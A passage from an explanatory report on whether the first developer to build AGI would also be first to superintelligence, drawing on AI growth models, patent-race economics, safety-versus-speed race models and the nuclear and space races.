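| 1.5 times | 2 times | 2 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 3 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 4 times | 10 times | 4.5 months | 18 months | 45 months |

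This condition holds for a growth curve of any shape, but it depends on strong assumptions. It requires that both developers start from the same AGI bar and aim for the same superintelligence bar, that the follower has the same speed advantage at every level of ability, and that neither developer affects the other. In practice, a follower may copy the leader's discoveries, which would raise m, while a leader that earns money from its AGI may buy more chips, which would lower m. If the leader pauses for D months, the tolerable lag increases by D. If the two were equally fast, the follower would therefore overtake a leader that paused for longer than its lead.

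The developers may also differ in their returns to research, which can matter much more than a few months' lead. If we ignore duplicated effort, each doubling in Eth and Davidson's formula takes 2^(1/returns − 1) times as long as the last. Suppose two developers both need a month for their first doubling after AGI, but one has returns of 0.9 and the other 1.1. A millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings, takes the first developer 46 months and the second 12. The second could reach AGI almost three years after the first and still complete the millionfold improvement sooner.

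Two developers could differ in this way if they had different research strategies, though it isn't obvious that they would, because how hard ideas are to find depends mostly on the technology. Eth and Davidson expect lower returns if progress requires large experiments, and higher returns if developers can make a lot of progress by improving prompts and the software around a model. Both 0.9 and 1.1 are well within the range of current estimates, so nobody can rule out a difference of this size.

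### Generation time

In the growth equation, A rises continuously, but in reality a developer builds a system, uses it for research and then builds a better one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that modellers have neglected it.

A singularity requires infinitely many improvements before a fixed date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the loop takes half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, all the generations fit into one year. If it takes a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. A singularity is also impossible if the generation time has any minimum above zero, however much each system improves on the last. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that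 surrounds it, take seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the rest of the system stays the same.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. Ord's simplest example is dA/dt = A log(A), under which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. In the equation with a power of A, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Other continuous equations allow a narrow range of growth between exponential growth and a singularity, but once Ord includes generation times, this intermediate growth becomes the default.

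He sketches a plausible explosion in four phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth accelerates. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, ability levels off near some ceiling.

If two developers follow this path three months apart, the ratio between their abilities grows in the second phase, stays constant in the third and shrinks in the fourth. The leader may become hundreds of times more capable than the follower and later have nearly the same ability, even though the lead is three months throughout. If superintelligence lies below the ceiling, the leader still reaches it first.

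Generation time also affects how easily an accident could put a rival ahead. Training runs can currently take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), so a leader with a three-month lead could lose all of it by repeating one failed run. If a generation took a week, the same lead would cover about 13 generations, and repeating a failed run would use up only one of them.

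Neither developer could easily tell how much time was left. Suppose a leader's systems improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord shows that growth rates can keep rising in this way forever without producing a singularity. He concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular form for the growth equation. This makes the overtaking condition hard to apply in practice, since it depends on T, which nobody knows until the leader has finished.

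### How much progress could fit into a year?

Forethought's model starts when a developer has AI that can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A developer might reach this point before or after AGI. Computing power then stays constant, nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons, and all further progress comes from software. Davidson and Houlden simulate the process many times, drawing four parameters at random from these ranges:

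| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress for each doubling of the parallel workforce | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. The chances that the same amounts would fit into four months or less are about 40% and 10%. "Years of progress" means progress at the recent pace, from hardware and software combined. They assume that software accounts for half of it, so three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software improvements.

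The initial speed-up may be the most influential guess. When asked directly, five AI researchers estimated that this AI workforce would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times. The geometric mean of their answers was 5, which corresponds to a tenfold speed-up of software alone. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, the equivalent figure was 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. They warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

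Even the initial speed-up would make a short lead much more valuable. Forethought assumes that AI software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. With an eightfold speed-up, a doubling would take about 11 days. A three-month lead would then amount to eight doublings instead of one, or a factor of 256, even if progress didn't accelerate any further.

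How long the transition takes depends on how far superintelligence is from this starting point. If the distance is three years of progress at the recent rate, a leader in the model has about a 60% chance of covering it within a year. A follower more than a year behind would then probably be too late, however many chips it had. If the distance is ten years, the leader's chance falls to about 20%, and a well-equipped follower has much better prospects.

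Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reach a broadly similar conclusion. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three subfields of AI. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed it. Even at that pace, a follower a few months behind could still catch up.

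The feedback loop probably isn't strong enough yet to accelerate progress without growth in other inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly calculate that each point now raises it by about 9%, though this figure is rising. These estimates cover AI before full automation, so they are only weak evidence against a later explosion.

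### How steeply returns diminish

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the AI workforce, r is below 1 and the explosion fizzles out. The growing number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law looks like good evidence for his argument.

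However, the equation already includes diminishing returns through β, so the dispute is about how steep they are. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the estimate is about five. They caution that both figures may be too high, but even much lower ones would exceed the threshold of 1. Returns were therefore well above the threshold even though sustaining Moore's law took far more researchers. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that alone doesn't show that an explosion would fizzle out.

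Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in areas such as chess. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a player whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially on the underlying scale. So whether improvement counts as linear or exponential depends partly on the choice of scale.

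The case for high returns in AI isn't strong either. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. With hardware held fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their own estimate from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

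Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. They also start from 1.4 for image recognition, double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because developers would have no extra computing power for experiments, and to 1.7 because they couldn't look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because software would be getting closer to its limits. Each step is reasonable, but a slightly larger reduction at any point would take the result below 1. The returns also keep falling in the simulation, so with the median values progress speeds up at first and then slows well before software reaches its limits.

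If Thorstad's pessimism is justified, the first AGI developer would be easier to overtake. Its transition to superintelligence would take longer, so a given speed advantage could make up for a longer lag. With a five-year transition, a follower with twice the computing power could reach AGI almost 20 months later and still be first to superintelligence.

### Whether experiments would hold up the loop

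AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for the same data centre. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits how much research gets done. For example, with σ = 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, even infinitely many researchers would only double the amount of effective research done with a fixed supply of chips.

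Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ with two versions of their model. Researchers and computing power substitute for each other easily in the baseline version, but not in the version based on experiments at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Forethought assumes σ = 1, between the two cases, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption is important.

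The disagreement is mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues write that if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson give reasons for thinking that small experiments might be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early. In interviews that Forethought cites, human AI researchers estimated that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress only 40% more slowly.

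But small experiments can be misleading. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a developer that tested only small models would have underestimated it. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. They suggest that better evidence could be gathered cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

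The bottleneck would affect which developer reaches superintelligence first mostly by lengthening the transition. A developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. If doubling both inputs doubles effective research, as these models assume, its speed advantage is the same for any σ. With λ = 0.6, it moves about 1.5 times as fast as its rival. Suppose this developer reaches AGI five months after the leader. If experiments aren't a bottleneck and the leader's transition takes 6 months, the leader reaches superintelligence first. If scarce computing power stretches the leader's transition to 24 months, the follower gets there about three months before the leader.

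Other bottlenecks could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI rapidly improves one part of AI development but not another. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the computation a model requires. If AI researchers reduce the computation for one to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. The leader would then stall until it improved the other process. A follower could catch up during the stall, and would overtake the leader if it improved that process first.

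AI might also become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow abilities that improve algorithms can accelerate without the broad ones that matter for the economy. Chan and colleagues note that AI can test changes to its own software quickly, whereas progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive real-world feedback. Superintelligence requires exceeding people in virtually all domains, so a leader could be far ahead in software and still need years of laboratory data. A follower that already had the laboratories might then reach superintelligence first.

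## Economic and game-theoretic models of races in stages

Growth models fix each developer's speed in advance, but real developers react to their rivals by giving up, spending more, cutting corners on safety or copying the leader. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied such reactions in patent races, where firms compete for an invention and the winner takes most of the reward. If AGI is the end of the first stage and superintelligence is the end of the race, their models give a rough idea of how often the winner of the first stage also wins the race. The economists weren't writing about AI, so the applications to AI developers below are inferences.

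### When a tiny head start is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm with a very small head start can drive its rival out. In the paper's simplest model, two firms work towards one discovery. A firm's chance of success at any moment rises with the time it has spent on the research. Neither can work faster than the other, so a firm that starts a day earlier always has a slightly better chance. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both stayed until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

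The follower then drops out at once, however small the leader's head start. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival that never quits. From then on, the leader would certainly stay and the follower would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. It quits even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. The result depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in experience.

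Fudenberg and his co-authors find that leapfrogging becomes possible when they split the race into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start work on the patentable design. A follower may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which can give it such an advantage that the old leader quits. Both firms may therefore be willing to compete for the preliminary invention, even though the whole race has room for only one firm.

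If experience keeps raising the chance of success in the second stage, as it might under recursive self-improvement, the firm that lost the first stage quits either immediately or after a fixed time without success. The first AGI developer would then usually also be the first to build superintelligence. If experience makes no difference in the second stage, a firm that reaches it late has the same chance of success as the leader from then on, and both stay in the race.

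In that last case, the leader wins if it succeeds before the follower enters the second stage, and otherwise each has an even chance. With a lead of L and an average transition time of T, the leader's chance of winning is 1 − ½e^(−L/T), assuming that the follower reaches the second stage and that the two developers' transition times are independent.

| Average transition time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 18-month lead |
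|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 82% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 6 months | 70% | 82% | 98% |
| 24 months | 56% | 61% | 76% |
| 60 months | 52% | 55% | 63% |

In the growth models, two developers on the same curve never change places, however long the transition takes. Here, luck determines when each developer succeeds, so the leader's chance of winning is close to 50% if the transition is long. Whether the follower gives up matters far more than whether experience helps. If the follower keeps going, and each developer's monthly chance of success rises in proportion to the time it has spent, a developer with a six-month lead wins 64% of the time instead of 61%, with the average time to success still 24 months.

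### How hard the leader and the follower try

Most followers have options in between quitting and carrying on as before. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, let firms vary their effort as the race unfolds. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. These results hold in their main model, which tracks only the gap between the firms, and under certain conditions in a related model that tracks each firm's position separately.

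Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, his doctoral thesis, had worked through a numerical example. The first firm to complete a given number of stages wins a prize, and the loser gets nothing. A firm's chance of completing its current stage in the next moment is proportional to its effort, but doubling the effort quadruples the running cost. For a race with two stages, he calculated these effort levels, as fractions of the value of the prize:

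| Position | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have two stages left | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| A has one left, B has two | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Both have one stage left | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

When A completes the first stage, B cuts its effort by about 30% but doesn't give up. If B then catches up, both work much harder than before. With its one-stage lead, A has an 80% chance of winning. It would have a 75% chance even if both made equal efforts, so the difference in effort adds only five percentage points.

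The number of stages between AGI and superintelligence also matters. Vickers's figures for a three-stage race imply that the first firm to complete a stage wins about 77% of the time, and that a firm with one stage left wins about 94% of the time against a rival with all three left. If AGI is one of many comparable steps, reaching it first is weaker evidence that an organisation will also reach superintelligence first than if AGI is the second-to-last big step.

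These models assume that the firms are equally good at research and want the prize equally. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) drops that assumption but also removes luck. The winner then often behaves as if it had no rival, and which firm wins depends partly on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm can therefore be closer to the finishing line and still lose. An AGI developer with impatient investors might lose this way to a richer rival willing to spend for a decade.

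### Profits between the stages

A patent race pays nothing until the end, but an AGI developer could sell its system long before it has superintelligence. Some models of AI races leave out this period. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the game ends when one player deploys AGI, and the follower's expected market share is close to zero. A model that stops at AGI can't show who would build superintelligence next.

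In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied two firms that compete continuously and earn profits that depend on the gap between them. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits, minus the cost of effort. Suppose two AGI developers would earn $4 billion each if level, but $15 billion and $1 billion if one pulled far ahead. The leader would gain $11 billion from pulling ahead and the follower would lose only $3 billion, so the leader has more reason to invest. If they would instead earn $10 billion each when level, the leader would gain $5 billion and the follower would lose $9 billion, so the follower has more reason to invest.

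Vickers's thesis contains a related result for a series of patent races. If the firms compete hard on price, the firm with lower costs wins every race and becomes increasingly dominant. With milder competition, the firm that is behind may win the next race, and the lead can keep changing hands. AGI developers that sell nearly identical systems and compete on price would resemble the first case. If customers wanted several suppliers, or demand exceeded what any one developer's chips could serve, the leader and the follower could both earn good profits, and the follower would have a stronger incentive to try to win the next race.

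Profits are only part of the explanation. Budd and his co-authors also found that firms may drift towards positions where they can make less effort, and that expectations can reinforce themselves. In some cases, the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader.

A follower can also choose a different line of research. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed budgets that each choose between two research paths. If they choose the same path, both succeed or both fail, so the gap never changes. Suppose the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. A follower that takes the worse path while the leader takes the better one gains a step 22.5% of the time and loses a step 27.5% of the time. It falls further behind on average but has a chance of catching up. Cabral proves this pattern only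 for two firms and paths that are almost equally promising, and in his main result the leader must also be far ahead. The model still gives one reason a follower might bet on a new paradigm that the leader considers less promising.

### Trading safety for speed

A developer with a small lead can also protect it by taking more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and its safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster. When μ is low, taking risks therefore matters more to winning than skill does.

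The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity, e. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
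|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also increase the risk, because a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. A leader that knows its rivals are far behind can take more care, but that doesn't make up for the danger in close races. When enmity and μ are both low, however, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

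If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the margin is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To beat it, the second team would have to set its own safety level just below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2, because the leader succeeds 40% of the time and its success is worth half as much to the second team as its own success would be. So the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety further, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

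The model has only one stage, but it can be applied to the race from AGI to superintelligence. A leader with a small margin can stay ahead if it accepts enough risk, but it may lose if it refuses to go below some level of safety. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.2, a leader that insisted on a safety level of 0.6 would lose to a rival that chose anything below 0.4. The AGI developer that cares most about safety may therefore be the easiest to overtake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar asymmetry between two states, where the frontrunner may pause while it is ahead and the laggard is tempted to cut corners.

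### When both firms prefer to slow down

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a full stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

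If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both can do better by slowing down. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so what happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety makes slowing down easier to sustain, but in one version of the model the firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

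A leader that slows down for safety can lose its lead. It races to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower races throughout. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed and the leader stops three months' work above the safe level. Safety research needs six months to catch up, so any follower less than six months behind will draw level first. Once level, the firms can slow down together. Knowing which firm built AGI first would then be little help in predicting which will reach superintelligence first.

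Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information usually increases the risk, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn after choosing a safety level. AI developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption, so transparency probably helps more than the older model implies.

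Secrecy can help a follower too. In another of the 1983 models, each firm can take one step per period at low cost or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's choice only in the next period. A follower one step behind may take two steps and draw level before the leader notices, but a follower two steps behind quits. Halving the delay in observing rivals also halves the largest gap at which a follower keeps competing. Secrecy among AGI projects could therefore keep more developers in the race, but it could also let a leader extend its lead without provoking a response.

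### Copying the leader

In a patent race, a firm can't begin the second stage until it has completed the first, but an AI developer might be able to skip a stage by copying a rival's result. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on each of three generations of models. A fast follower, meaning a rival that stays close by copying, buying or stealing what the leader has made, obtains the third generation and uses it to build the fourth. The follower has paid to develop one generation instead of four. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, this recursive self-improvement might help the follower as much as the leader that paid for the first three generations.

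The saving alone doesn't put the follower ahead, since the leader had the third generation earlier and has probably started on the fourth. Copying replaces the follower's old lag, however long, with the time it takes to get the copy. If the leader needs six months per generation and the copy arrives after one month, the follower must work more than 1.2 times as fast as the leader to finish the next generation first. If the copy takes three months, the follower must work more than twice as fast. The follower could spend the money it saved on chips to speed up, though the leader may have sales revenue to spend too.

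The leader's obvious defence is to keep its best model for internal use. It could sell a weaker general model, powerful but narrow models, or only the products its AI makes. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, so that nobody can run a large staff of AI researchers on it. Even unrestricted access would usually give a customer only the model's outputs. The customer could reproduce some of the model's abilities by training its own model on those outputs, a method called distillation, but this is less useful than having the original.

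This defence works well against customers but not against someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because a thief doesn't depend on the model's release. The thief would still need enough chips to run it at scale, so the main danger comes from rivals that already have large data centres. The revenue and user data that the leader gives up matter little if superintelligence is three months away, but the leader may need the revenue if the transition takes five years. The fast-follower argument is therefore strongest when the transition is slow, which is also when a follower has the most time to use the copy.

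### One leading project or many

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the speed of the transition to superintelligence largely determines how many projects will compete. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it takes many years, several projects could go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible for lengths in between.

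*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, recounts two of Bostrom's reasons why copying may not be enough for the other projects to catch up. An organisation of AI systems with a common goal would have less disloyalty than a human one, and so fewer leaks. Even a rival that knew exactly what the leader was doing would need time to switch to the better approach.

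Wu objects that rivals may make their own breakthroughs, that secret projects may be closer than the leader knows, and that the leader may hit a bottleneck while others catch up. These objections are strongest if the transition is slow, since a transition that took a week would leave a rival little time for its own breakthrough.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against the idea of a single leading project since at least 2008, when he debated it with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks progress usually comes from many small innovations by many contributors, which spread as people copy, buy and adapt them. A project that tried to improve itself in isolation would compete with the combined efforts of everyone else. Hanson therefore expects many projects to advance more or less together.

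The disagreement is partly about how much of the relevant research the leader does itself. Suppose the leader makes 30% of all useful improvements, everyone else makes 70%, and improvements simply add up. If the leader keeps its own improvements secret but uses everyone else's, it advances about 1.4 times as fast as a rival limited to the other 70%. If AGI then makes the leader's own research ten times as productive and nobody else has AGI, the leader advances more than five times as fast as that rival. Hanson's account fits present AI research fairly well, because developers use many of the same ideas, but it could stop fitting if only one developer had AGI for a time. It might well still fit if several developers reached AGI within months of one another, or if the leader sold access.

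Even if Hanson is right, the first organisation to build AGI could also be the first to build superintelligence. But its success would owe less to having built AGI first, and outsiders would find it harder to predict.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

None of these models was designed for the whole path from AGI to superintelligence, and each captures only part of it.

| Model | What fits AI developers | What doesn't fit |
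|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, one stage | Experience raises the chance of success | A late starter can't work faster, and a firm that stops can't return |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, two stages | A lucky breakthrough can change the order | Everyone knows at once when a firm completes the first stage |
| Harris and Vickers | Developers adjust their efforts to their rivals | In Vickers's example, only the winner earns anything |
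| Budd and colleagues | Developers earn money during the race | There are only two firms |
| Cabral | Followers can try a different research path | Budgets are equal and fixed |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety work can cost time | Each team chooses its safety level only once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Developers can pause and resume | AI never raises the maximum speed of research |
| Fast follower | A model is easy to copy once someone has its weights | A rival may not be able to obtain the leader's best model |
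| Bostrom | AGI could greatly speed up the leader's research | The transition may take years |
| Hanson | Developers build on shared ideas | AGI research may stay inside one company |

The assumption that followers quit when they expect a loss is especially doubtful. A patent race offers one prize, while an AI developer that finishes second to AGI can still sell its systems, and a government might keep funding it for reasons other than profit. Such a follower would stay in the race, so the leader can't rely on its rivals quitting. However, most of the models leave out recursive self-improvement, which could shorten the leader's transition so much that even a determined follower has too little time to catch up.

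## Earlier technology races that had two stages

The models don't establish how often the winner of an early stage also wins the harder stage that follows. Two well-documented races had different outcomes. In the nuclear race, the United States built both the first atomic bomb and the first hydrogen bomb. In the space race, the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States landed the first people on the Moon.

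### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei. In the two-stage design, the explosion of an atomic bomb compresses and ignites a separate mass of fusion fuel, so a country needed the atomic bomb before it could build the hydrogen bomb. Ivy Mike, the first full test of the two-stage design, released 10.4 megatons, more than 400 times as much energy as the first atomic test.

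Five countries had tested both by 1968:

| Country | First atomic test | First successful two-stage test | Months between them | Months behind the US, atomic | Months behind the US, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 88 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 75 | 49 | 37 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 61 | 87 | 60 |
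| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102 | 175 | 190 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 32 | 231 | 176 |

The United States was first to test both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, but its lead over the Soviet Union shrank by about a year between the two. To overtake, the Soviet Union would have had to get from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb more than twice as fast as the Americans did, but it was only about 1.2 times as fast. Britain had almost no chance of overtaking, since it tested its first atomic bomb four weeks before Ivy Mike, the first American hydrogen bomb test.

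China overtook France in the race to the hydrogen bomb. It tested its first atomic bomb 56 months after France but took 70 months less to go from there to a hydrogen bomb, so it finished 14 months ahead. Chinese physicists had started on the theory of the hydrogen bomb before China's first atomic test. France concentrated at first on atomic bombs for its aircraft, and its designers did not settle on a workable two-stage design until 1967. A follower that starts on the second stage early can therefore make up a lag of several years, especially if the leader has other priorities.

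Nine of the ten possible pairs of countries kept their order, which suggests that early leads tend to last. But even the shortest of these leads was about three years, so the results provide little evidence about whether a lead of a few months would last.

The American victory was also less secure than the table suggests. The United States put little effort into the hydrogen bomb for several years after 1945. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and Ivy Mike followed 33 months later. If the Soviet Union had needed only 33 months after its own atomic test, it would have had a hydrogen bomb by the end of May 1952, five months before the Americans. The United States still finished first despite its slow start because the Soviet Union was slow too.

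Part of the reason was that Soviet designers first pursued a different idea, in which layers of fusion fuel surround the atomic core. The device they tested in August 1953 released 400 kilotons, about a twenty-sixth of Ivy Mike's energy, and they couldn't scale the design up to megatons. If this device counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American lead was nine months instead of 37. The Soviet Union was the first to drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, in November 1955. Ivy Mike had been too large for any aircraft to carry, and the Americans first dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft six months after the Soviet test, although they had stockpiled hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry since 1954.

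*Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, suggests that the race for that weapon is a better guide to present AI than the race for the atomic bomb. Both involve scaling up a powerful technology that already exists, two geopolitical rivals that each fear the other will gain the upper hand, leaks from the leading laboratories, and a major computing bottleneck. Leaks seem to have helped the Soviet Union more at the first stage than at the second. Spies enabled it to build a first atomic bomb that was close to a copy of an American one, but its physicists appear to have worked out the hydrogen bomb's two-stage design largely by themselves. If AI follows the same pattern, an organisation that reached AGI by copying might still take a long time to reach superintelligence.

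### From orbit to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, almost four months before the United States launched its own. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, ten months before John Glenn became the first American to do so. But the United States landed the first people on the Moon, on 20 July 1969, and the Soviet Union never landed anyone there.

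The Moon landing came 99 months after Gagarin's flight, so the Soviet lead of ten months was about a tenth of the time that the next stage took. In the nuclear race, the American lead was more than half as long as the time the United States took to reach the second stage. A follower therefore needed a much smaller advantage in speed to overtake the leader in the space race than in the nuclear race.

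The Soviet lead also came from a rocket that was of limited use in the race to the Moon. Sputnik and Gagarin flew on versions of the R-7, an intercontinental missile that Soviet engineers had made very powerful because they expected it to carry a heavy warhead. A Moon landing required a much larger rocket, which neither country had yet built. The American Saturn V flew successfully on its first launch, in November 1967. The Soviet N1 had 30 engines in its first stage, and its builders never test-fired the complete stage on the ground. All four N1 launches failed, including one less than three weeks before the American landing.

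The American effort grew sharply after Gagarin's flight. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and by 1966 NASA was spending more than 4% of the federal budget. The Soviet leadership didn't approve a landing programme until August 1964 and gave it much less money. The American response was the opposite of Vickers's two-stage example, in which the firm that loses the first stage cuts its effort by about 30%. The United States had publicly lost two contests, and it cared about the loss of prestige as well as the prize.

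NASA ran one lunar programme and divided the work among contractors, while in the Soviet Union rival design bureaus competed for the same money. Sergei Korolev, who had led the work on the R-7, fell out with the country's leading engine designer over which propellants to use, and had to get the N1's engines from a bureau that specialised in aircraft engines. He died in January 1966, three years before the N1 first flew.

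However, the United States had helped to choose the goal while it was behind. In April 1961 Kennedy asked his advisers which space projects the country could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because the Soviet Union would need a rocket about ten times as capable as its existing ones. If Kennedy had chosen a space station, the Soviet Union might well have been first again; it launched the first station in 1971. An AI developer that is behind at AGI can't choose the next milestone in the same way, so the space race probably makes overtaking look easier than it would be.

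### Bostrom's table of lags

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies that both considered strategically important:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
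| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

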